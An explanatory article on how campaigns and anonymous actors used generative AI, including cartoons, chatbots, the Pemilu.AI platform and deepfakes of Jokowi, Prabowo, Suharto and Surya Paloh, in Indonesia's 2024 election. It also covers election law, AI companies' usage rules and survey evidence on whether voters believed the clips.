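# AI-generated deepfakes and campaign content in Indonesia's 2024 general election

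## What kind of election was it, and who policed the campaign?

Indonesia's general election of 14 February 2024 was among the first large elections in which parties and candidates openly used generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. One campaign used it to turn a former general into a cartoon. A party used it to make a deepfake of a dead president, and other people made deepfakes of living politicians. A deepfake is realistic audio or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

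Voters elected a president and vice-president, who run as a pair. On the same day, they elected the 580 members of the House of Representatives, a second chamber for the regions, and provincial and local assemblies. The General Elections Commission (KPU) registered 204,807,222 voters. People could vote if they were at least 17, or if they were or had been married. The electorate was young. *Indonesia's political parties draw up strategies to entice Millennials, Gen Z* (Suhenda, 2023) gives the KPU's figure of 106 million voters under 40, about 52 percent. The KPU's higher figure of 58 percent is for Generation Z and millennials together, which includes people aged up to 43.

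### Candidates and result

Three pairs stood for the presidency.

| Ballot number | Presidential candidate and running mate | Main parties behind them | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anies Baswedan and Muhaimin Iskandar | NasDem, PKB | 40,971,906 | 24.95% |
| 2 | Prabowo Subianto and Gibran Rakabuming Raka | Gerindra, Golkar | 96,214,691 | 58.59% |
| 3 | Ganjar Pranowo and Mahfud MD | PDI-P | 27,040,878 | 16.47% |

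Anies was a former governor of Jakarta and Ganjar a former governor of Central Java. Prabowo, the defence minister, had run in 2014 and 2019 and lost both times to Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi. Jokowi had served the two terms that the constitution allows. His party, PDI-P, the largest in parliament, nominated Ganjar, but Jokowi favoured Prabowo. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) described his backing as implicit, and Prabowo's running mate was Jokowi's eldest son. Rezwan's *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election* noted critics' allegations that the president had interfered in the contest.

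Prabowo won more than half the vote, so there was no second round. Turnout in the presidential election was 81.48 percent. The KPU declared the result on 20 March in Decree 360, the news agency ANTARA (2024) reported. Both losing pairs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decree. The court rejected their petitions in full, although three judges dissented and would have ordered a new vote in several regions, according to ANTARA's *KPU tetapkan Prabowo-Gibran jadi Presiden-Wapres terpilih Pilpres 2024* (2024). The KPU confirmed Prabowo and Gibran as the winners on 24 April, and they took office in October.

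### Suharto, Prabowo and the age rule

The dead president was Suharto, an army general who ruled Indonesia for three decades under an authoritarian system called the New Order, until he resigned in 1998. Golkar, the party he used to hold power, came second in the 2024 House election with 102 seats and backed Prabowo for president.

Prabowo's own ties to Suharto are closer than Golkar's. He is Suharto's former son-in-law and was a New Order general who once commanded the special forces. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *Reflecting on the changing use of social media in political campaigns*, he allegedly took part in human rights abuses in East Timor, Papua and Jakarta, and was dishonourably discharged from the military in 1998. Prabowo has always denied the allegations. He presented himself as a fiery nationalist and commanding leader in his two earlier campaigns, but in 2024 he adopted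 a *gemoy* image, slang for cute and cuddly.

Many of the voters Prabowo was courting had no memory of these events, since millions of them were not yet born when the army dismissed him. RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, observed in January 2024 that young voters nonetheless dominated his support, and inferred that his association with Suharto did not trouble them. That inference may be hasty, because some may not have known the history, and others may have known it but cared more about jobs. The latter is closer to Melbourne Asia Review's explanation of his appeal.

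Gibran could run only because the law changed four months before the vote. The Election Law (Law No. 7 of 2017) set a minimum age of 40 for president and vice-president, and Gibran, the mayor of Surakarta, was 36. On the morning of 16 October 2023, the Constitutional Court rejected petitions to lower the limit to 35. That afternoon, in what the South China Morning Post called an unexpected twist, it opened the race to some candidates under 40. Almas Tsaqibbirru, a law student in Surakarta, had petitioned for an exception for people with experience as regional heads. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 90/PUU-XXI/2023* (2023) gives the new rule, which requires a candidate to be at least 40 or to hold or have held an elected office, including that of a regional head. The judges reasoned that an age limit alone did "intolerable injustice" to younger politicians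 who had won the public's trust at the polls.

The chief justice, Anwar Usman, was married to Jokowi's sister. Within a day or so of the ruling, Janti (2023) reported concerns about a conflict of interest in *Presidential age minimum ruling raises conflict of interest concerns*. The court's ethics council received 21 complaints about the ruling and removed Anwar as chief justice on 7 November, the news site VOI reported. But the ruling stood. The KPU brought its candidacy rules into line with it in *Regulation of the General Elections Commission Number 23 of 2023* (2023). On 29 November, one day into the campaign, the court, under a new chief justice, rejected a challenge to the reworded clause (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *New Interpretation of Presidential Ticket’s Age Limit*, 2023).

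### Hoaxes in 2019 and the first AI clips

Much of Indonesians' fear of AI in 2024 came from the 2019 election, when online falsehoods were common and almost nobody needed AI to make them. The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi deepfakes?*, published in June 2023, gives monthly counts from Kominfo, the communications ministry. The ministry found 175 hoaxes in January 2019, 501 in April when the vote took place, and 280 in September. These counts include only the hoaxes officials found, so closer monitoring may explain some of the April peak. They also don't measure how many people saw or believed each hoax.

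Jokowi was a main target of hoaxes, which accused him of being ethnic Chinese, a communist and hostile to Islam, all damaging charges in a country with a large Muslim majority. Melbourne Asia Review describes how such campaigns worked in the presidential elections of 2014 and 2019 and the 2017 election for governor of Jakarta. Political consultants and influencers framed religious and ethnic grievances for social media, and "buzzers", people paid to spread particular content, amplified them. Prabowo and Anies were both familiar with this kind of politics before 2024. Prabowo had courted Muslim groups in 2019 as the choice of religious scholars, and Anies had won Jakarta in 2017 amid hard-line Islamist hatred of his Christian, ethnic Chinese opponent.

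AI content then began to appear, at first as a joke. On 28 April 2023 a Twitter account posted a recording in which Jokowi seemed to sing "Asmalibrasi", a hit by the band Soegi Bornean. It drew more than 5 million views, and Soegi Bornean's guitarist at first thought the president really had covered his song. Dozens of other covers followed on YouTube, with a synthetic Jokowi singing K-pop and songs by the Indonesian girl group JKT48. One user put Jokowi's face and voice on the singer of the Arctic Monkeys.

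Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, warned in The Jakarta Post that anyone could now download face-swapping software for free. Crude photoshopped images had been enough to cause an uproar in past elections, he said, and people had trusted video as the most authentic evidence. In July 2022, a deepfake had already shown Anies supporting a charity worker accused of embezzling donations, apparently to discredit Anies.

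The fear was reasonable, though 2024 differed from 2019 in ways unrelated to technology. Jokowi and Prabowo had fought two bitter head-to-head elections, but in 2024 three pairs of candidates ran, and Jokowi's son was on Prabowo's ticket. RSIS expected the three-way race to reduce polarisation but warned that it could return in a second round. A week before the vote, Aribowo Sasmito, a co-founder of the fact-checking organisation Mafindo, told Reuters that disinformation had been limited compared with 2019.

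### Who did what

Four institutions had some control over what campaigns and their supporters presented to voters. One of them, the KPU, runs elections: it registers campaign teams, stages the presidential debates, announces the results and writes a regulation for each stage of the process. Its *Peraturan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 15 Tahun 2023* (2023) set out the detailed rules for this campaign, replacing the rulebook from the 2019 election.

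Bawaslu, the Election Supervisory Agency, monitors the campaign and handles alleged violations. Its regulation told supervisors to watch campaign material and methods, among other things (Bawaslu, 2023). How a complaint proceeds depends on the kind of offence, according to IFES Indonesia's *Law of Republic of Indonesia Number 7 Year 2017 Governing Elections* (2017), an unofficial English translation of the Election Law. If Bawaslu finds enough evidence of an administrative violation by a campaign team, it passes the findings to the KPU, which must settle the matter the same day. If it suspects an electoral crime, it consults police and prosecutors in a joint body called Gakkumdu and hands the case to the police within 24 hours. The police then have up to 14 days to investigate, prosecutors up to five days to bring the file to court, and the court up to seven days to decide.

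Those deadlines are short for a criminal case but long compared with how quickly a video can spread online. The campaign lasted about eleven weeks, from 28 November 2023 until the three-day quiet period before the vote. A complaint about a clip from the last few weeks of the campaign could still be open on election day even if the authorities met every deadline.

Kominfo, as the Ministry of Communication and Information Technology was then known, labelled online hoaxes and had content taken down, regardless of who posted it. This made it the institution best placed to act on an anonymous fake. It was not an election body and did not judge whether a campaign had broken the Election Law.

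The Constitutional Court can strike down or reword a law that conflicts with the constitution, as it did with the age limit, and it also hears disputes over election results. Under the Election Law, a losing presidential pair has three days to file an objection, and the court has 14 days to rule. The objection may concern only vote counts that affect who wins or who reaches a second round. A complaint that a rival had misled voters with AI did not, on its face, fit that procedure.

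### What the Election Law forbade

The Election Law defines campaigning broadly, as persuading voters by presenting a contestant's vision, mission, programme or self-image (*citra diri*), a term it does not define. It allows campaigning on social media and in online advertising, and campaign messages may combine text, sound and pictures and may be interactive. An AI-drawn portrait or a chatbot fits that description, although legislators presumably did not have either in mind when they passed the law in 2017.

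Article 280 lists ten things that campaign organisers, participants and teams must not do:

- question the state ideology Pancasila, the preamble of the constitution or the unitary state;
- threaten national unity;
- insult a person, a candidate, or anyone's religion, race, ethnicity or group;
- stir up conflict between people or groups;
- disturb public order;
- threaten or call for violence;
- destroy or remove a rival's campaign material;
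- use state facilities, houses of worship or places of education;
- use the symbols or other attributes of people or parties not standing in the election;
- promise or give money or gifts to people who attend campaign events.

Insults, violence, damage to rivals' campaign material, outside symbols and gifts are electoral crimes. A Constitutional Court ruling had loosened the ban on campaigning at certain venues before the campaign opened. In August 2023 the KPU's chairman said the commission would revise its rules to allow campaigning at places of education and government facilities, according to VOI's *KPU Chair*.

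The list does not ban lying or mention manipulated images, audio or video, and the government had not written binding rules on AI tools. Someone who wanted Bawaslu to act against a deceptive clip would have had to argue that it broke another rule, such as the ban on insulting a candidate or setting groups against each other. A fake that made a candidate look foolish or disloyal might do neither. The article also covers only organisers, participants and teams, and someone with no link to any campaign is hard to place among them. A separate 2008 law on electronic information dealt with false information online.

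### Cartoons, labelled impersonations and deceptive fakes

News reports have often called everything synthetic in this election a "deepfake" or "AI content", which makes it hard to tell what people objected to. Most cases can be settled by asking whether an ordinary viewer could mistake the clip or picture for a real recording, and whether its makers disclose that AI produced it.

The chubby-cheeked cartoon of Prabowo on billboards was not a deepfake, because viewers would not have mistaken it for a photograph. For the same reason, an AI label would have told them little about whether the scene was real. Critics could still object that the cartoon gave a misleading impression of him, but that is an old complaint about political advertising, and it would apply equally to a cartoon drawn by hand.

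A labelled impersonation is a deepfake whose makers disclose that it is one. The Suharto video that Golkar politicians released in January 2024 is an example, because it carried a notice that AI had generated it. Viewers who read the notice knew that Suharto had not spoken the words. The party still gained the use of the face and voice of a dead president, who could not refuse, and whatever authority they still had with voters.

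A deceptive fake is a deepfake that its makers pass off as real. RSIS gives the example of a video that seemed to show Jokowi making a speech in Mandarin. Kominfo exposed it as a hoax. Rumours about his ancestry had circulated in 2019, so someone might have wanted voters to believe the video was real.

The song covers of 2023 don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They were realistic, and their makers probably expected people to recognise them as jokes, but the guitarist of Soegi Bornean did not at first. A labelled impersonation can become a deceptive fake if somebody crops out the label and reposts it as genuine, even though the face and voice are exactly as the party made them.

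## How did the campaigns use generative AI?

At least some of the cartoons of Prabowo began as photographs. Adriansyah, a 25-year-old artist, and his wife, Lusi Yulistia, used Midjourney, an American image generator, to make commissioned pictures of Prabowo and Gibran. Lusi told Reuters that she used the program only to restyle an original photo to suit a theme. The cartoon Prabowo had big eyes and chubby cheeks, made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled his cat, Bobby.

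The campaign put the character on billboards, banners, stickers and T-shirts. The character also appeared in TikTok filters and in an advertisement for a dairy product, where it wore a primary school uniform, according to Prawira, Asy’ari and Alawi (2026), in *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024*. In Asia News Network's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023), a spokesman admits that AI created the children in a television commercial. He said the commercial therefore complied with a KPU prohibition, presumably one on involving children in campaigns.

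Supporters could also use the campaign's Fotober2.ai app to generate images of themselves with Prabowo and Gibran, for example at a graduation or on a fishing trip. Waty, Ihsan and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Imaginary Contens in the 2024 Presidential Election* that the app first asked for the user's gender, age range, province and body shape. They conclude that the campaign also used it to profile voters. The questions would have allowed that, although body shape is also obviously useful for generating a person's image. Prawira and colleagues cite a figure of 55 million viewers across social media within 40 days. This probably counts many people more than once, since 55 million different viewers would be more than a quarter of the electorate.

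The *gemoy* persona is months older than much of the AI-generated art of Prabowo. Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, said after the first debate in December 2023 that pundits had noticed the strategy since May. Internet users gave Prabowo the nickname, and his team adopted it and built a dance around it. The pictures of him with Gibran probably date from October or later, since Gibran joined the ticket that month. Midjourney made it easy to put the cuddly Prabowo into many different scenes.

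### Did the cartoon win young voters?

Prabowo's *gemoy* (cute) image may have won him some votes. Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta, told Reuters that she would vote for him mainly because he was *gemoy*. In January 2024 the pollster Indikator Politik found that he had the support of more than 60 percent of Generation Z voters and 42 percent of millennials, more than either rival had in that group. But a poll of voting intentions does not show whether these voters were drawn by his AI-generated cartoon, his dancing or his running mate, the president's son.

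TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views by early February, or roughly 93 for every registered voter, so the total must include many repeat views. The cartoon featured prominently in these posts, but the tag could also cover footage of the real Prabowo or attacks on him.

In *The great rebrand*, Tapsell uses surveys from a month before the vote to argue that *gemoy* content on TikTok mattered to Prabowo's popularity. About 60 percent of Indonesians had heard of the *gemoy* campaign, and over 70 percent of those liked it. Among daily TikTok users, 61.6 percent said they were likely to vote for Prabowo and Gibran, compared with about 40 percent of daily X users.

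TikTok's users are younger than average, and Prabowo was popular with young voters anyway. People who already liked him may also have watched more of his videos. The surveys covered the *gemoy* campaign as a whole, of which the AI pictures were one part. To isolate the pictures' effect, a researcher would have to show some voters the AI cartoon and others a photograph or a hand-drawn cartoon, then compare their opinions of Prabowo.

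Prabowo also had much bigger advantages. Tapsell, an Indonesia specialist at the Australian National University, considers Jokowi's support the most important factor in the race and writes that Prabowo's popularity surged after the deal that put Gibran on his ticket. Jokowi had an approval rating of around 80 percent, and his backing gave Prabowo access to the influencers and buzzers who had promoted the president for years. Indonesia at Melbourne linked Prabowo's lead to both the rebrand and the choice of Gibran.

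Tapsell reports an estimate that Prabowo spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals. Social media advertising was probably a small part of this. Columbia Political Review's *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto’s Presidential Campaign* (2024) puts it at just over $144,000 for the last three months. Putting an AI-generated picture on billboards across the country costs far more than generating it.

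Some observers thought the cartoon's appeal wore off. Ismail Fahmi, a social media analyst, told the broadcaster CNA that people liked the new image at first, but that sentiment plummeted when they saw Prabowo's "true colours" in the debates, where he made fiery remarks and seemed infuriated by criticism (Rayda, 2024, *Indonesia Elections 2024*). Tapsell instead describes Prabowo complimenting his opponents and breaking into his dance when the debates got heated, though the two accounts may describe different moments.

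Ten days after Rayda's report, Prabowo won in the first round, so any fall in sentiment did not lose him the election. Online success did not predict the result for his rivals either. VOI's *Claims To Defeat 'Gemoy' Chaos In Social Media, AMIN National Team* reports that Anies's team claimed in late December that its discussions with young people were beating *gemoy* on social media. Anies finished a distant second. The cartoon probably helped Prabowo, but the case that it decided the youth vote is weak.

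### Criticism of the pictures

Tapsell calls Prabowo's strategy "toxic positivity", meaning constant good cheer and talk of unity that leaves no room for criticism. Prabowo avoided Indonesian journalists who might have asked about his military past or his plans. He was the only candidate not to answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. Tapsell argues that fact-checkers had prepared for deepfakes and disinformation but had no ready answer to obviously artificial pictures that contained no explicit lie. Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI, called such flattering material "softfakes" and urged people not to dismiss it as funny or cute.

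Defending the campaign's approach early on, an official quoted by Tapsell said that voters were tired of elections built on attacks and accusations, and that *gemoy* was an oasis. Adriansyah, the artist, said that AI "gets people interested" in politics. This defence has some merit after the elections of 2014 and 2019. Putri's example supports it in that she was a first-time voter with a candidate she liked, but the main reason she gave for choosing him was unrelated to what he would do in office.

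The most serious part of Tapsell's criticism is about Prabowo's avoidance of scrutiny, and a candidate can avoid journalists without any help from AI.

Artists objected to AI specifically. Under the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"), they said image generators appropriated their work and campaigns were taking jobs from illustrators. Other users replied that AI was simply technological progress, and that artists who objected should stop posting their work online. Prawira and colleagues describe this argument using interviews and posts that mostly had more than 500 interactions. Their method is good for identifying what people objected to, but it can't show how many voters cared.

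Ganjar's team seems to have listened. It had used AI pictures of Ganjar, 55, in trendy outfits, but later bought an illustration from an artist on X and put it on a billboard in Yogyakarta. Ganjar wrote in January that AI images were good but handmade ones felt more alive.

In November 2023, Ganjar's campaign also released videos of a Ganjar-Mahfud hot air balloon flying by the National Monument in Jakarta, and some viewers tried to check whether it was there. The team explained that the balloon was a concept made with AI, partly in response to vandalism of its billboards. Waty and colleagues note that the realistic footage could mislead people. It was easier to mistake for a real recording than the cartoon of Prabowo was, though it was not a deepfake because it did not fabricate a real person's words or actions.

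### Chatbots and volunteers' tools

Prabowo's digital volunteer group, PRIDE, launched PrabowoGibran.ai in South Jakarta on 20 December 2023. More than 600 volunteers came and another 5,000 joined online, according to VOI's *Prabowo-Gibran Digital Volunteer Launches First Political AI In Indonesia*. The platform tracked online sentiment and supplied AI-generated art and campaign messages for volunteers to post. It was meant to help 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers, but it is unclear how many used it.

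PRIDE's national coordinator, Anthony Leong, said the aim was to campaign positively without attacking other candidates. Even so, thousands of volunteers sharing material from one source can make support look more spontaneous than it is. Ismail told Rayda that AI had also made work easier for buzzers, who used to write their own comments but could now generate hundreds in seconds with a single prompt.

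The Prabowo campaign launched a chatbot in December and withdrew it soon afterwards because it had said that Pancasila, the state ideology, has seven principles instead of five. Reuters reported that the chatbot was still offline in early February. Ismail described how such a mistake can happen. When he asked one candidate's chatbot, which he did not identify, about the seventh principle, it produced a sixth and a seventh. Such chatbots generate plausible text, and their answers often build on false assumptions in the question. The campaign could not check every answer before a voter saw it, as it could with a poster.

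Ganjar's chatbot, Ganjar Twin AI, answered users' questions and explained the pair's 21 programmes. Its makers drew on his speeches, media statements and biographical books to imitate how he spoke. Pangeran Siahaan, a campaign spokesman, told Rayda that users could get the answers Ganjar might give. A voter could mistake one of these generated answers for a promise that Ganjar had never made.

Ganjar's team also had an internal dashboard that used OpenAI's technology to search online data, predict talking points and send real-time alerts about what people were saying about him. All three presidential campaigns told Rayda that they used AI to map target voters, plan strategy and monitor results, but they refused to name their tools or consultants. These private uses may have mattered more than the chatbots, but there is much less evidence about them.

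### Pemilu.AI

Candidates for lower offices could buy similar help. Political consultant Yose Rizal launched Pemilu.AI (*pemilu* means election) on 20 July 2023 and called it the world's first campaign platform based on generative AI. Five months later, PRIDE advertised its own platform as Indonesia's first political AI.

Pemilu.AI combined official statistics, interviews, social media posts and local news for a candidate's district. The candidate added political priorities and chose an image to project. "Humble" and "religious" were the most popular choices, Rizal told Reuters. The software then suggested which groups to target and how, and wrote speeches, slogans, advertisements and social media captions for those groups. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

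Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023) gives the one-off prices:

| Office sought | Price |
|---|---|
| City or regency assembly | Rp 29 million (about US$1,840) |
| Provincial assembly | Rp 99 million |
| House of Representatives | Rp 149 million |
| Regional Representatives Council (the second chamber) | Rp 249 million |

Rayda describes the cost as a small fraction of what candidates might spend on a traditional consultant. Supporters argued that such tools gave ordinary candidates what only rich ones could otherwise afford. Rizal said he had about 700 clients, which Reuters could not confirm. If that figure is right and every client paid at least the lowest list price, sales were at least Rp 20.3 billion (about US$1.3 million). By Rizal's count, more than 300,000 people were seeking seats, so 700 clients would be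 only about one candidate in 430.

Rizal told Rayda that the platform did not serve presidential candidates, because that would have required data from the whole country. *AI in Context* (Duffy, 2024) nonetheless describes it as one of the apps that Prabowo's campaign used. This looks like a mix-up, because the Reuters report that Duffy cites does not link the platform to his campaign.

### Did Anies use AI?

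Anies's spokesman, Angga Putra Fidrian, told Rayda that Anies preferred not to use AI in his campaign because it was artificial, and that he favoured real conversations with voters. Four days later, Reuters reported that his campaign had launched a WhatsApp chatbot in January that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about his policies.

Later research has not settled whether Anies used the WhatsApp chatbot. Waty and colleagues say he did, but they rely on secondary sources for this, so their paper does not independently confirm it. They find no evidence of AI images in his social media strategy. Prawira and colleagues say his campaign rejected generative AI as a political stance, but their sample of Anies material consists of images from X and Instagram, where a WhatsApp chatbot would not appear. None of these accounts cites a launch announcement from the campaign.

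Anies probably avoided AI pictures and preferred human illustrators, while his digital team used AI for text and analysis. Razi Thalib, the head of that team, told Reuters that the continued adoption of AI was only natural. Rayda's own report includes the admission that all three campaigns used AI to map voters, so the spokesman's denial can't have covered every use of AI. The evidence for the chatbot comes mainly from Reuters.

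### The AI companies' rules

Much of this activity appears to have broken the rules of the companies whose technology the campaigns used. In January 2024, a month before the vote, OpenAI (2024) said it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning, because it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion. It also banned chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates. Midjourney's terms, which Duffy quotes, forbade creating images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election.

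Google was more permissive than OpenAI, which prohibited Pemilu.AI. Google told Reuters that its only restriction on using its Bard chatbot for political campaigning was a ban on misinformation. Rizal was testing a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI and said that Google's sales team had approached him.

The people who made the Indonesian tools gave weak explanations. Rizal said Pemilu.AI did not engage in "the creation of political campaigns" and only supported candidates' decisions, but he had called it a campaign platform at its launch, and it wrote slogans and advertisements. Lusi acknowledged that Midjourney limited political content but said she was only restyling photographs. Midjourney's ban was based on an image's purpose, so starting from a photograph made no difference.

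Anies's chatbot, as Reuters describes it, clearly falls under OpenAI's ban on campaign applications. Ganjar's AI imitation of himself would also have broken OpenAI's impersonation rule if it ran on the company's models, but published accounts link OpenAI only to his dashboard.

OpenAI said it was investigating the tools Reuters had identified, and that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its technology being used in the election. But nine senior campaign staffers had told Reuters that it was used. Leong said PrabowoGibran.ai used OpenAI technology, and Rizal named the models behind Pemilu.AI. It seems unlikely that so many people in rival campaigns would invent the same supplier, especially since naming OpenAI meant admitting they had broken its rules. Some may still have exaggerated, because a link with the maker of ChatGPT was good publicity.

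OpenAI may not have been able to see how campaigns were using its models, because developers can put their own products between the model and the campaign. Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the company's picture of how people used its models probably did not match reality. Pemilu.AI also ran on Microsoft's cloud service, and if it reached the models that way, OpenAI may have had less information about it. Microsoft declined to discuss its customer.

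No outcome of the Indonesian inquiry is publicly known. OpenAI updated its election statement in May, October and November 2024 with news about the United States and Europe but nothing about Indonesia. It did act elsewhere. In January 2024 it banned the developer of a bot imitating the US presidential hopeful Dean Phillips. It later published an account of an operation around Ghana's election, with details such as one X account's follower count (1,535). It also banned users in the Philippines who had generated short comments in bulk to promote President Marcos, according to Asia News Network's *OpenAI bans Philippine users behind pro-government drive*.

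Midjourney did not answer questions from Reuters about the Prabowo cartoon. A month after Indonesia voted, the company began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US election. O'Brien (2024) reports in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that the company listed 11 employees, and that its chief executive, David Holz, did not want to spend all his time policing political speech. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still ban campaign images.

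OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now allow a campaign to use the company's services to draft a speech that a person will deliver or to brainstorm slogans, but still forbid public campaign chatbots and messages tailored to particular groups of voters. Under these rules, Pemilu.AI could help a candidate write a speech but could not produce targeted advertisements, and Anies's WhatsApp chatbot would still be prohibited.

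## Which deepfakes circulated, and did voters believe them?

The best-known deepfakes of the election showed Jokowi speaking Mandarin, Prabowo and Anies speaking Arabic, Suharto asking for votes, and a party chairman scolding Anies. A Golkar politician published the Suharto video under his own name. The makers of the others appear to have stayed anonymous. All three presidential campaigns denied using AI to spread disinformation.

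### Speeches in Mandarin and Arabic

An 80-second video of Jokowi's supposed speech in Mandarin appeared on YouTube in October 2023. Rayda reported that the upload soon disappeared but copies spread on messaging services, especially among critics eager to portray the president as pro-China.

Kominfo exposed the fake by finding the original footage. On 26 October Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a director general at the ministry, said the visuals were identical to those of a dinner speech that the U.S.-Indonesia Society had put on YouTube in November 2015. Someone had apparently used AI to change the words. According to *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (Lahur, 2023), the ministry found that Jokowi had spoken Indonesian at the dinner, whereas Rayda says he spoke English. Either way, he was not speaking Chinese, so the debunking holds. This kind of check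 needs no AI-detection software, but it works only if the faker reused footage that somebody can find.

In November, two more videos appeared at around the same time, one of Prabowo and one of Anies, both apparently speaking fluent Arabic, which neither man speaks. Many of their supporters took the videos as evidence of learning and strong Islamic credentials. Nuurrianti Jalli, a media researcher, explained in The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* that people in Indonesia, which has the world's largest Muslim population, see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a Muslim leader.

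The Prabowo video reused part of a speech he had given in Indonesian at the defence ministry that same month. Kominfo labelled the video a hoax on 9 November, so its maker took little more than a week. Admirers or pranksters may have made these clips.

### Golkar's Suharto video

Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted the Suharto video on 7 January 2024. Subadi's *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik* (2024) gives that date for TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, and Baharudin's *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (2024) gives it for X. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* gives both 6 January and "Sunday", which was the 7th, so the 6th is probably an error or a time-zone difference. Priyono's *Countenancing Disinformation* gives 8 January, based on Aksa's YouTube upload,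 which apparently came a day after the other posts.

An AI-generated video almost three minutes long shows Suharto, who died in 2008, in a batik shirt and black cap. He asks viewers to elect Golkar representatives who can continue his dream of Indonesia's progress. He recalls the toll roads, dams and primary schools of his presidency and credits Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono and his successor, Jokowi, with continuing the work. He also says he dreams of modern schools for AI and cybersecurity.

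The video asked viewers to vote for Golkar's legislative candidates. Subadi's transcript does not mention Prabowo or the presidential race, so reading the video as an endorsement of him is an inference. It is an easy inference to make because Golkar backed Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law, for president. One commenter thanked Suharto and predicted that his son-in-law would carry on his ideals.

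Dara Nasution, a senior Golkar digital official, told Reuters that the party made the image with the image generators Midjourney and Leonardo AI. For the voice, it combined in-house technology with software from ElevenLabs, an American voice-cloning company. Subadi thought the eyes looked too sharp and the head and hands moved stiffly, but he found the Javanese accent convincing.

Reuters reported that the clips carried a mark identifying them as AI-generated, and Baharudin describes a disclosure in Aksa's caption. Baharudin reported 4.2 million views on X within five days, BenarNews reported at least 4.5 million, and Chen, in *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, reported more than 4.7 million. The figures presumably come from the same counter on different days.

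Nasution called the videos "positive messages". Aksa said the aim was to remind people how important their votes were, and added that he was proud of Suharto for developing the country. Gugum Ridho Putra, of the election advocacy group TAPP, warned that people could use AI to manipulate and mislead voters. Many X users objected to making a dead man campaign. Anton Pratama, a retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told Chen that he feared the dictator's ideology was becoming popular again. Labelling the videos as AI-generated partly addresses Gugum's concern, but not the objection to using a dead man or the fear that Suharto's ideology is regaining popularity.

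Subadi sorted 305 comments on Aksa's posts and found 134 negative, 131 neutral and 40 positive. On X, 65 of 100 were negative, compared with 27 of 100 on Facebook. Fewer than half of all the comments were negative, so Subadi's conclusion that social media users disapproved of the video is too strong. The sorting was also inconsistent, since Subadi uses the comment about Suharto's son-in-law as an example of both a neutral and a positive comment.

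### The scolding of Anies

About two weeks after the Suharto video, a video with fake audio began circulating in which Surya Paloh, the chairman of NasDem, seemed to rebuke Anies, whom his party was backing. A voice resembling Paloh's complained that Anies was always at the bottom of the polls and was giving the party leaders a headache. A voice resembling Anies's replied that he had tried his best in the debates.

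*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) suggests that the aim was to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet. Anies told a rally in Yogyakarta on 23 January that people had to be critical because AI could now produce realistic sound and pictures.

This fake was harder to disprove than the Mandarin speech because there was no original footage of the supposed private conversation to look for. Experts told Rayda that the voices were similar but that the word choice, pronunciation and phrasing were out of character, which is weaker evidence than a matching video. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, chair of the fact-checking organisation Mafindo, said that AI-made audio was among the hardest material to check and that the available technology gave only 70 percent confidence (Fajriansyah, 2024, *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election*).

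### How many voters believed the clips?

Muhtadi and Wihardja provide the best evidence on belief. They used a panel survey run by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, and the Indonesian pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). The sample was 2,020 voters in 34 provinces, chosen at random in stages to represent the electorate. Interviewers spoke to them face to face from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the campaign, and interviewed 1,919 of them again from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end.

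In February, interviewers played respondents the Paloh clip and the Arabic clip of Prabowo. They asked whether respondents had seen each clip before and whether the conversation or speech had really taken place.

| Clip | Had met it before | Believed it | Doubtful | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

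Muhtadi and Wihardja describe this as low exposure, but 23.2 percent of the electorate is more than 47 million people. Some of them may have seen the clip in a news report that exposed it as fake. The Paloh clip was also at most a few weeks old at the time of the survey, while respondents had had about three months to forget the Arabic one.

More people believed the Arabic speech than had come across it before the survey, which was possible only because the interviewers played it to them. The belief figures therefore don't show how many voters the clips deceived during the campaign. If people who had already come across a clip believed it at the same rate as everyone else, a rough estimate is that about 4 percent of voters had seen and believed the Paloh clip during the campaign, and about 5 percent the Arabic one. The real figures could be lower if earlier viewers had heard the debunking,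 or higher if a trusted friend had sent them the clip.

The survey is also weak evidence of how well voters can spot fakes. Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, states that 60 to 75 percent of respondents could identify deepfakes. But these respondents answered "doubtful", as would someone who distrusts every political video. The interviewers would have had to play some genuine clips as well to distinguish people who can spot fakes from people who distrust everything.

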